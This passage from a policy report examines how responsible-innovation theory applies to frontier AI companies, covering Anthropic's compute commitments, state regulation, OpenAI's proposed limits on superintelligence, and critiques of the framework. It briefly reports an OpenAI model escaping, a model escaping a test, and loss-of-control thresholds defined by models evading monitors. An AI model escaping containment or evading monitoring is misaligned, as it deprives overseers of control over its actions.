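Blok and Lemmens conclude that scholars need to rethink innovation itself, because adding consultation to ordinary commercial innovation will not be enough. They suggest studying open-source and other shared projects. This suggestion is awkward for frontier AI because a developer that publishes a model's weights gives up some secrecy but also lets anyone remove the safeguards.

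In *A Framework for Responsible Innovation in the Business Context* (2017), Lubberink, Blok and colleagues compared responsible innovation with social innovation and sustainable innovation, two ideas already common in business. Responsible innovation differed from both because it considered possible harms, included a way to respond to uncertainty, and put innovation under democratic governance. They judged that companies could not realistically achieve democratic governance.

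Some companies already use methods that fit the framework, such as running scenario exercises, holding focus groups and adjusting products after launch. But companies mostly consult customers, suppliers and technical experts, usually to fill gaps in their knowledge rather than to get help with moral questions. They also tend to be selective about what they share, when and with whom. There is little evidence that they question the values behind their work. METR's reviews for Anthropic fit this pattern closely, since they brought in expert knowledge under a confidentiality agreement and did not deal with the company's aims.

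*Responsible innovation in business* (Brand and Blok, 2019), a later reply partly from the same group, identifies three conflicts between public deliberation and a competitive market. Deliberation takes time and money, so a company that skips it may get to market first. Openness can help competitors. Boards and investors make the final decisions, largely because shareholders, who are paid only after a company has met its other obligations, bear much of the financial risk.

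Brand and Blok cite a case in which researchers tried to introduce early deliberation into a small technology project. The organisation refused because its relations with stakeholders kept changing and it was short of time and resources. The researchers accepted that this was reasonable.

All three conflicts stem from a distinction that the economist Albert Hirschman drew in 1970 between exit and voice. Dissatisfied customers usually exit by buying from someone else, while dissatisfied citizens usually use their voice by complaining, organising or voting. Markets respond mainly to exit, but responsible innovation depends on voice. Brand and Blok warn that a company may offer critics a limited voice to quiet them.

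Brand and Blok leave scholars with two options and do not choose between them. One is to keep the ideal and change corporate governance, patent law and the market to make room for it. The other is to ask companies for less openness and consultation, and to judge them more by the results of their innovations. Brand and Blok treat the net effect of consultation on a company's ability to innovate as an open empirical question.

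### How well the objections apply to AI developers

Secrecy is a smaller obstacle for AI developers than Blok and Lemmens' argument suggests. METR has read unredacted reports and models' raw reasoning, and has published its criticisms without revealing the companies' methods. People can discuss many of the framework's questions with even less access. For example, they can discuss who would gain from automated research without knowing how Anthropic trains Claude. But the warning about exaggerated claims is well founded. Without METR, readers would have believed that all 16 employees in Anthropic's survey thought its model fell short of the threshold.

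Competition limits how long a company can deliberate more than whether it can deliberate at all. OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra in September and had a replacement on sale in mid-November. A citizens' jury meeting over several weekends during a model's testing would fit into a delay of that length, but a two-year public inquiry would not. OpenAI and Anthropic cannot fairly plead a lack of resources, as the small organisation in Brand and Blok's example could, because they have already consulted about 1,000 people at a time.

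Capability thresholds partly solve the problem of foresight because they are conditional promises, but they would not have detected a harm like that of biofuels, which emerged slowly and indirectly through prices. Consultation did not detect it either. Such harms are a reason to keep monitoring a technology after release and to be ready to change it, so the biofuels case supports responsiveness more than it undermines the framework.

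Hirschman's distinction between exit and voice raises the most serious problem. A business that dislikes Claude can switch to another model, but Hugging Face could not have protected itself from OpenAI's test by ceasing to be a customer. Nor can people avoid a pandemic by refusing to buy the model that helped cause it. The market offers no exit to people harmed in these ways, so they have the strongest claim to a voice.

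The philosopher Joseph Heath would object to giving outsiders a say inside the company. As Brand and Blok explain, he thinks that companies serve the public by competing, and that deliberation belongs in politics. But he also holds that companies must not exploit market failures, so they should minimise the costs they impose on others and should not oppose regulation meant to correct such failures. Even under this fairly minimal ethic, OpenAI would have owed Hugging Face protection from its test, though it would not have owed anyone a say in whether to build the model.

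The objections therefore count mainly against expecting a company to voluntarily give outsiders authority over its purpose. AI developers are still responsible for looking ahead, examining their assumptions and changing course.

### Lock-in and Anthropic's spending commitments

Blok and Lemmens describe Collingridge's dilemma as an information problem followed by a power problem. The power problem, often called lock-in, is that an established technology is hard to change. Anthropic's finances show how a company can become locked in to a technology before society does.

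While preparing to go public, Anthropic disclosed $895.4 billion in infrastructure commitments, with some payments extending to 2045, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). An amended filing of 10 November raised the total to $900.9 billion, mostly for computing. Of that, $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026, and Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

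The first year's payments come to about $1.4 billion a week. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to *Fortune*'s November article *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Four quarters at that level would total $68 billion, which is slightly less than the payments due, and the company has other costs to cover. It has been growing fast and will probably earn more than that, but its contracts more or less require it to. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that its customers can leave at any time.

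If Anthropic held back its next model for six months because a public panel had raised a serious objection, it would still owe about $35 billion over that period at the first year's rate. It could go on selling its existing models and use the spare computing power for safety research, so the delay would not waste all of that money. But if a competitor released something better in the meantime, Anthropic could lose customers while still owing these payments. Its suppliers do not require it to build any particular model, but it needs a great deal of revenue to pay them, which gives its executives a reason to doubt any argument for stopping.

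The lock-in is partial. About a quarter of the $895.4 billion ($213.8 billion) is subject to contractual conditions or termination rights. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models at the end of November, when these commitments were already in place. So the contracts do not rule out a pause, but they make a long one much more expensive. The SPICE partners, by comparison, gave up one experiment within a £1.6 million project and carried on with the rest.

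The contracts also affect when outsiders need to be involved. SPICE's critics complained that the panel met after the funders had awarded the grant. A panel reviewing an Anthropic model in 2028 would meet years after the company had agreed to pay for much of its computing power. Signing such a contract is the closest thing a private developer has to a grant decision, but none of the three scaling policies treats it as a time to ask what the money is for. Anthropic could address that question in its Risk Reports, at least for its largest contracts.

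### Who could take the funder's place

EPSRC was a public body that controlled the funding and had no share in any profits. No one inside or around an AI company meets all three conditions.

Boards and trusts come closest in formal power. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can require an outside review, and OpenAI's board can reverse a decision to release a model. Their members can see confidential evidence and could ask why the company is building a model at all. But the public does not choose them, and they do not fund the company.

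Brand and Blok discuss several ways to broaden company boards. Jeffrey Moriarty argues that companies would balance people's interests better if each group of stakeholders elected its own directors. Glen Whelan would extend voting rights to employees, customers, suppliers and representatives of civil society. The building-materials company Lafarge took a milder step by forming stakeholder panels to discuss sustainability and biodiversity and make recommendations to the board. Whelan considers arrangements outside the board too weak, but they are cheap and quick to set up, and an AI company could start with one while its shareholders debated the other proposals.

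Investors have money, but they are not independent of the companies they fund. In June, Fortune (2026) put Amazon's stake in Anthropic at roughly $74 billion, made up of $42.2 billion in notes convertible into shares and $32 billion in non-voting stock. Amazon had also agreed to invest up to $20 billion more. In principle, it could attach conditions to that money, much as a research council would. But Anthropic has promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud services over a decade, and Amazon sells Claude to its own business customers. Amazon therefore benefits from Anthropic's growth as an investor, supplier and reseller, and has little financial reason to question that growth.

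Large customers have no formal role, but they have leverage because they can leave. A bank could refuse to buy from a developer whose safety claims no outsider had checked. If many customers did this, they would need a common standard. Gurzawska, Mäkinen and Brey (2017) list certification among the incentives that could lead companies to innovate responsibly, along with reputation, critical consumers, committed employees and governance. Certification would probably work best for risks that customers share, such as a model that sabotages their work. A company that buys Claude to replace its call-centre staff has little reason to speak up for those workers.

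That leaves the state, which has a public mandate and can bind every competitor in its territory at once. A funder's easiest way to exert control is to withdraw a grant, but the state has made no grant to these companies, so it has to use law instead.

### What legal duties add to a voluntary policy

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it, though companies mostly choose their own thresholds and safeguards. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model, report critical safety incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. The state can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, which is a small sum for a developer with billions in revenue.

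The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. The Code is more detailed than the Californian law. It specifies four risks that companies must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Companies must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. With some exceptions, they must have independent evaluators test their models.

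OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 to meet these requirements, so comparing it with the voluntary Preparedness Framework gives a fair idea of what law adds. The new framework covers manipulation and loss of control, which the voluntary policy had dropped or left under research. It describes three tiers of increasing danger for loss of control, though most of this is still exploratory. A model reaches the top tier if, among other things, people who monitor it and its written reasoning can no longer reliably tell whether it is evading human control.

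OpenAI also accepted new duties to explain itself. It must document why it considers a model's risks acceptable and list foreseeable conditions under which that justification might no longer hold. This is useful for reflexivity because it makes the company work out in advance how it might be wrong. OpenAI must assess at least once a year whether the whole framework is still adequate, and it must publish the reasons for any material change within 30 days. If it finds that it has not followed the European rules, it must write and carry out a plan to correct this.

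Other additions concern responsiveness. OpenAI has an incident plan that users, regulators or journalists can trigger by reporting a problem, and the company must pass reportable incidents to the authorities. Every six months it decides whether to update the safety report on its most capable models. It can skip an update if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, which saves work but could leave the report outdated if the release is delayed.

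The document does much less for inclusion. Consulting outsiders remains optional, and OpenAI's lawyers oversee changes to the text. After an incident, OpenAI will consider whether to contact anyone beyond the authorities, but it doesn't commit to contacting a company in Hugging Face's position. Companies are asked under the Code to consider risks to society as a whole, but OpenAI lists only the four systemic risks that the Code specifies.

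The US federal government has relied on less formal pressure. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's October analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, calls this a licensing system in practice.

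The government thus showed that it could stop a release, which no reviewer under a scaling policy can do. But in November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that officials would not disclose how the arrangement worked. The public therefore could not judge what the government was responding to when it made companies respond to its demands.

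Members of Congress have proposed putting such powers into law. In December, the AI policy publication Transformer compared three proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by 4 December.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model, which would put the burden of proof on the developer, as the stage-gate did in SPICE. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies. It would also make developers liable to third parties for their models' unintended actions, so a company in Hugging Face's position would have a claim after the event. The draft would let the regulator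 require limits on how fast capabilities grow, which would come closest to a funder's control over the direction of research. Most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

The table gives this report's reading of each measure against the four dimensions.

| Measure | Anticipation | Reflexivity | Inclusion | Responsiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's act | Catastrophic risks only | Company must publish and justify changes to its framework | Company must describe its use of outside assessors; no role for the public | Incident reports; fines for breaking its own framework |
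| EU Code of Practice | Four named risks and a duty to look for others | Written case for accepting a risk; regular assessment of the framework | Independent evaluators, with exceptions | Updated reports, and no release if the risk is unacceptable |
| US arrangements of 2026 | Government access before release | No public account | Companies and officials | Government has forced a withdrawal |
| Bills before Congress | Government evaluations | No main provision on a company's aims | Government evaluators, inside companies under one draft | Regulator could block a model |

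None of these measures requires a company to justify building a more capable model. Heath might reply that this is right, because elected legislators have already spoken for the public. That is a fair defence of an act passed after open debate, but a poor one of an arrangement whose rules officials will not publish. Even a well-designed law reflects what legislators thought when they passed it, so a public body would still need to consult people again as models changed.

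### OpenAI's call for shared limits

OpenAI's November proposal to limit superintelligence is also an argument against relying on individual companies to restrain themselves. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, its chief executive and president, want AI companies to agree on the limits. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a company would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing each one. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the two executives want shared rules because they think careful companies would otherwise fall behind. They wrote that OpenAI's September pause had come "at a real competitive cost".

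This testimony is useful because a company that would like credit for its caution is admitting that caution is a competitive disadvantage. The testimony also serves OpenAI's interests. OpenAI paused after one of its own models had escaped, and rules that slowed every company would protect its position while it dealt with such problems. In the same post, OpenAI praises competition for giving people choice and helping to prevent a concentration of power. An agreement among the leading companies could weaken both effects without independent supervision.

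OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Lower scores are better, and a perplexity of ten means roughly that the model's prediction of the next word is as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely words. Different companies could calculate the score on the same text, which makes it attractive as a common measure. But it would not directly measure what a model gains from later training or from tools, which matters a great deal for cyberattacks. OpenAI would base the first limit on whether people can still monitor what models do, which is more directly related to the danger but much harder to reduce to one number.

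The proposal also lacks an enforcer. Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it or what would happen if they did not. Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning, called the plan a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". That is a little harsh, since a duty to prove that safeguards work would be a real limit if someone independent judged the proof. Without such a judge, each company would decide for itself whether its safeguards were good enough to pass a limit.

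Altman and Brockman leave it to society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. OpenAI had already taken this position in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), where it wrote that people around the world should democratically decide the bounds for AI systems and admitted that it did not yet know how to design a mechanism for doing so. More than three years later, it has proposed a unit of measurement but still no mechanism. The bills before Congress would at least give American companies a regulator with the power to say no. Chinese developers would remain outside its authority unless the American and Chinese governments agreed on limits.

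## Whether the framework fits general-purpose AI

Even a regulator with all of EPSRC's powers would find it hard to ask a company like OpenAI the questions SPICE faced. SPICE's engineers were testing one device with one main intended use. A general-purpose model has more uses than its developer can list, more than a billion people already use such systems, and a newer model usually arrives within months. These features make public deliberation harder, mostly by changing what people should deliberate about and when.

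### Models with no single purpose

If a member of the public asks what a new model is for, its developer can honestly reply that the customers will decide. Some people go further and argue that companies should not have to answer for the harms of generative AI because it is a general-purpose technology. Grimmelmann and Widder examine this argument in *Moral and Legal Responsibility for General-Purpose Technologies*. They find it puzzling, since it is unclear why a technology's good uses should cancel responsibility for its bad ones, but they do not reject it outright. They identify six factors that explain when it is persuasive.

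The excuse that a maker can't control how its product is used seems weak for frontier developers. A toolmaker loses sight of each hammer once a shop has sold it. OpenAI tested Astra for its ability to carry out cyberattacks, limited who could use the most advanced functions and kept monitoring the model after release. A company that can test for a use, block it and watch for it has much more responsibility for that use than the toolmaker does.

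Computing researchers noticed that the purpose of their work could be hard to define well before the current AI models. *Responsible Research and Innovation in the Digital Age* (2017), by Marina Jirotka and colleagues, draws on interviews with British computing researchers, funders and professional bodies between 2011 and 2013. Some researchers thought it might be inappropriate even to try to predict the effects of their work, because companies and users adapt software in ways its designers do not foresee. The interviews also suggested that the purpose of any one piece of research becomes harder to identify as digital systems merge.

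Responsible innovation has been applied to open-ended technologies before. Nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at extremely small scales, has uses in many industries and was one of the first fields where the approach developed. In 2006 social scientists in Flanders started a project called NanoSoc with two nanotechnology institutes. They asked scientists, stakeholders and citizens which directions the research was likely to take, and then which of those were worthwhile.

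The same two questions would work for AI. A model may have no single purpose, but the people who decide to build it have reasons, a budget and some idea of who will pay for it. They also choose which abilities to improve. A panel could discuss whether a company's next model should be better at automating AI research or at tutoring children without listing everything else people might do with it.

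Developers could not always deliver what such a panel wanted, because related abilities tend to improve together. A model that gets better at repairing software will usually get better at attacking it too. The panel would then have to decide whether the repairs were worth the danger and who should have access, which are still questions about purpose.

### Early engagement with a technology already in use

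NanoSoc's organisers wanted to influence nanotechnology before companies had settled on products. It is years too late to do the same for chatbots, or to convene a panel on whether they should exist, because people already use them at work and at school.

The next generation of models is different because developers must make new decisions about whether to train each one, use it internally and release it. OpenAI held back its largest planned training run for part of August 2026, so it evidently thought it could still delay the run. A panel could have considered the run's purpose while OpenAI was checking its safeguards.

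Each new decision still depends on earlier ones, such as contracts for computing power. Engagement at each generation can therefore change the next decision but will rarely reverse previous ones.

Late engagement also lets people draw on experience of a technology, an advantage that supporters of early engagement tend to overlook. Some researchers told Jirotka and colleagues that people can identify the risks of basic computing research only once they see how others use it. The people consulted about SPICE had to imagine a 20-kilometre hose and a deliberately cooled planet, whereas a teacher today can describe how chatbots have affected homework. However, people who rely on a product may be reluctant to restrict it, and that reliance is part of what Collingridge warned about.

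### The pace of AI development

Eleven months passed between the SPICE panel's review and the cancellation of the balloon test. Anthropic published five versions of its scaling policy between February and July 2026, about one every five weeks. An eleven-month review of the first version would have finished in January 2027, after four newer versions had been published.

Software can also spread much faster than a physical technology. Jirotka and colleagues call this the "rhythm of ICT" (information and communications technology). A developer may finish a program, release it and see it go viral on the same day, with little or no oversight.

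*Responsible Innovation and Responsible AI in an Era of Accelerated AI Development* (2025), a report from the Future of Being Human initiative at Arizona State University (ASU), takes this worry furthest. It argues that ethics boards, public engagement and voluntary principles cannot work well if AI abilities jump every month and laboratories keep their breakthroughs secret. An OpenAI research tool drafted the report, and Andrew Maynard, who directs the initiative, reviewed and edited it. The report starts from *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves while governments race each other. Because its argument depends on that scenario, it offers only limited evidence about actual AI development.

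Deliberation can be faster than the comparison with SPICE suggests. The panel questioned the scientists on a single day, and the later consultation was small. A well-staffed organisation could do both in weeks, especially if it had already recruited and briefed a standing panel.

Important questions also change more slowly than policies do. Anthropic reworded its threshold for automated AI research in April and again in July, but the question of whether anyone should automate AI research stayed the same. A panel could spend several months on that question and leave the wording to specialists. It would be too slow to deal with a model that had escaped from a test, but the decision to stop such a model doesn't require public deliberation.

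Some of the haste is a political choice. Inglesant (2025), in *Responsible AI*, warns that the AI boom "threatens to run like a steamroller over responsible innovation". He cites a British government plan that he thinks pushes social concerns aside so that the country can become an "AI maker". A government could instead require companies in its jurisdiction to allow more time for deliberation.

### A worldwide public and dangerous evidence

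A model released in California can affect people almost anywhere, and no panel can represent all of them. SPICE did not solve this problem either. Particles in the stratosphere would have changed the climate of countries whose people had no part in the British consultation. Watson called off the test partly because there was no international agreement on such research.

A company could put the same question to panels in several countries and publish each panel's answers separately. OpenAI has already consulted people around the world about how its models should behave, so recruitment is not the main obstacle. The panels would probably disagree. The ASU Future of Being Human initiative reports that people in poorer countries are asking for access to AI as well as a say in its governance, and some of them might see a delay that reassured Europeans as another way of keeping poorer countries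 behind. The company would still have to decide what to do, but it could no longer claim to know what humanity as a whole wanted.

Some evidence, such as the working attacks that Astra built from newly found flaws, is too dangerous to show to any of these panels. This limits what the panels can check more than what they can discuss. To confirm that the company's summary of the evidence was fair, they would need specialists who are independent of the company and can see the evidence.

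### A framework without ends or a ranking

Other objections to the framework do not depend on AI's speed, reach or range of uses. The four dimensions describe how to deliberate but not which goals innovation should serve. Stilgoe and colleagues also concede that the dimensions can conflict, but give no rule for deciding which should prevail.

Suppose a company has a model that would help doctors in places with few specialists, but its testers cannot rule out that the model would also help someone make a biological weapon. A representative panel wants it released at once. Inclusion favors release, while anticipation favors waiting. Under a scaling policy like OpenAI's, the company must have adequate safeguards before releasing a model that reaches the policy's threshold, whatever the panel prefers. This requirement may lead to the wrong decision in some cases, but staff at least know what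 to do.

Defenders of the framework usually argue that a fixed ranking would settle in advance the questions the public is supposed to discuss. That is reasonable for a research council, which can take its time and refuse a grant, but less helpful to a company that has to decide this month. One solution would be to use thresholds to set a minimum level of safety and deliberation for choices above it.

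The European version of the framework does name some goals. René von Schomberg, who worked on it at the European Commission, defined responsible research and innovation in 2011 as a process in which innovators and others respond to each other, aiming for the "acceptability, sustainability and societal desirability" of the results. The Commission connected this to challenges such as climate change, health and ageing, and to shared European values. These goals are so broad that almost any AI company could claim to serve them, and European values are an awkward standard for a product that people use worldwide.

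### The neglect of power

The most detailed political criticism is van Oudheusden's *Where are the politics in responsible innovation?* (2014). He examined the European version and the NanoSoc project and found that both left little room for politics, by which he meant how people gain and contest power.

Van Oudheusden argues that advocates of responsible innovation pay too little attention to what happens inside a discussion. NanoSoc's organisers assumed that including more people would produce better science policy, and they relied on everyone to cooperate. But many of those involved thought the public was ignorant and needed scientific education. The organisers did not confront this disagreement and kept appealing for collaboration. Some participants resisted the discussion on those terms, and nothing in the design prevented them from acting strategically. He concludes that participation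 became unworkable.

An AI company would have far more power over a discussion than the nanoscientists did. It would know more about the technology than anyone else present, and it would probably pay for the meeting, write the briefing papers and choose the question. Asking everyone to be open and respectful would not remove any of those advantages.

Van Oudheusden also points out that choosing deliberation is a political act. People who care most about economic growth, or who think existing democratic institutions can handle new technologies, are at a disadvantage before the discussion begins. Someone who believes that faster AI progress will save lives could reasonably see a long consultation as a victory for the other side. An organiser could reduce this bias by asking participants to weigh the harms of delay as seriously as those of going ahead.

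Unlike elected politicians, participants in a deliberation have no mandate to make anyone follow their conclusions. Van Oudheusden advises supporters of deliberation to learn to use political influence. The SPICE case supports this advice, because pressure from campaigners and the press probably did at least as much as the procedure itself to stop the balloon test. This suggests that a company could safely ignore a panel with no allies in politics or the press.

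### What its advocates concluded after ten years

In *An unfinished journey?*, Owen, von Schomberg and Macnaghten (2021), three of the framework's early advocates, review its record in Europe. They start with a workshop in Brussels in May 2011, where few if any of the delegates had heard of responsible research and innovation. The European Commission later set aside €462 million for the programme that included it, and the programme was due to have funded about 150 projects by 2020.

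Owen and colleagues think the idea lost much of its ambition. It was meant to change how people choose and direct innovations, but Commission officials divided it into six "keys" that matched work the Commission's science programme was already doing: public engagement, gender equality, ethics, science education, open access and governance. They then dropped governance because it seemed too hard to implement.

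The keys were practical because researchers could understand them and officials could measure progress. Some dealt with real problems, such as the disadvantages women face in science. But a project could satisfy them without anyone asking whether the research should go ahead. In computing, the Commission funded separate projects to accompany the main technical research, and these did not create a self-sustaining culture.

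The record in Britain is also mixed. *Organisational institutionalisation of responsible innovation* (Owen, Pansera and colleagues, 2021) found that the approach was well established inside EPSRC by 2013 but had made limited progress among university researchers, who had competing ideas of what responsibility required.

Owen, von Schomberg and Macnaghten still think the original ambition is necessary. They want responsible innovation to challenge the assumption that innovation is good in itself, and they ask whether it should always seek consensus or also allow open disagreement. This partly answers van Oudheusden's criticism. A less sympathetic reader could conclude that an idea with so much funding and official support should have achieved more in ten years.

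Public funders offered researchers money to adopt the framework and still got patchy results. AI companies have weaker reasons to adopt it, so voluntary uptake would probably be worse. Scaling policies could also repeat what happened to governance as a key. OpenAI tracks a risk only if it can measure it, so the questions that are hardest to measure are again the easiest to leave out.

### Whether deliberation would distract from catastrophes

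Some people who work on AI safety would object that the framework asks for too much attention to issues other than catastrophic risk. An engineered pandemic could kill millions of people, while most other harms from AI are smaller or easier to repair. If a company had to discuss jobs, education and the future of mathematics in the same process, its staff and senior managers might have less time for the few risks of irreversible harm. Participants might also prefer to discuss familiar problems rather than a disaster that has never happened.

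The history of AI governance partly supports this objection. The ASU Future of Being Human initiative notes that most earlier frameworks for responsible AI addressed issues such as biased lending and transparency in recruitment, and that extinction risk reached high-level policy discussions only in 2023. Institutions with a broad view of responsibility had therefore paid little attention to the most extreme dangers.

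The objection is a good reason to keep the two kinds of work separate. A company can leave its biological tests to specialists, with their own budget and authority, and have other people organise a panel on purposes. The panel would take some of the executives' time, but companies of this size already employ people to deal with customers, investors and governments.

Wider participation might strengthen the case for caution. Unlike most members of the public, specialists inside a company have colleagues, salaries and often shares that depend on the next model. Nobody knows how much weight a well-informed panel would give catastrophic risks, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's large public exercises did not cover them. It would be worth finding out before assuming the public would get the priorities wrong.

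### Attempts to adapt the framework

Several people have adapted responsible innovation to computing or AI, but no frontier company seems to have used any of their versions to decide whether to train or release a model.

Jirotka and colleagues started from EPSRC's shortened version of the framework and added four subjects for researchers to consider: product, process, people and purpose. "People" covers what computing scholars call the problem of many hands, where so many people contribute to a system that nobody seems accountable for the result. Their framework leads researchers from general questions to more detailed ones, and they expected users to challenge and revise it.

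The interviews gave this version a better basis in computing practice than the original had. The team also built a supporting website, which they described as only a starting point. But they designed it mainly for researchers and the organisations around them. A scientist at OpenAI could use the questions to think about a training run but would gain no power to delay it.

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, adapted the approach for government. *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023), a workbook for civil servants, presents a framework called "CARE and Act", intended to build habits of critical reflection at every stage of an AI project. Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission helped test the workbook's activities. Of these adaptations, this is the clearest case of a practical trial, although testing a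 workshop exercise does not show that the exercise changes a project.

The workbook largely avoids the problem of generality by covering specific uses, such as predicting which roads will need repair. A council can ask what that system is for and whom it might harm. The same method would suit organisations that buy a general-purpose model for a specific job, but it would not settle whether the developer should have built the model.

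Stilgoe's writing on AI is more concerned with purpose. In *We need a Weizenbaum test for AI*, a 2023 editorial in *Science*, he proposed judging AI by its value to the public instead of by how well it imitates people. He named the test after Joseph Weizenbaum, who built an early chatbot in the 1960s and later criticized AI. The idea suits general-purpose models because people can ask who benefits from a system without agreeing on a single use for it. But a company would still need a procedure for answering that question.

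Reis proposes an interactive story for workers in companies that affect international politics. The software would assign each player one of about ten character types inspired by historical technologists and leaders, and colleagues would then discuss the results for up to an hour. Reis recognises that employers may discourage such reflection and that workers differ in how much they can change. Even if the exercise persuaded an engineer that the race with China was a bad reason to hurry, the engineer's managers would still set the schedule.

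The ASU Future of Being Human initiative changes the framework the most. It compares scaling policies to emergency brakes, but points out that the companies control the brakes. Its suggestions include treaties to cap computing power, an international inspectorate, licences for large training runs and systems that automatically shut down a model if it exceeds set limits. It still considers responsible innovation useful, but "insufficient alone".

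Most of these suggestions come from arms control, nuclear inspection and engineering, so they would supplement the framework more than adapt it. They would provide some of the authority that van Oudheusden found missing, but an inspector can check whether a training run stays under a limit without asking why anyone wants to do the run. Governments would still need a way to involve the public when they set the limit.
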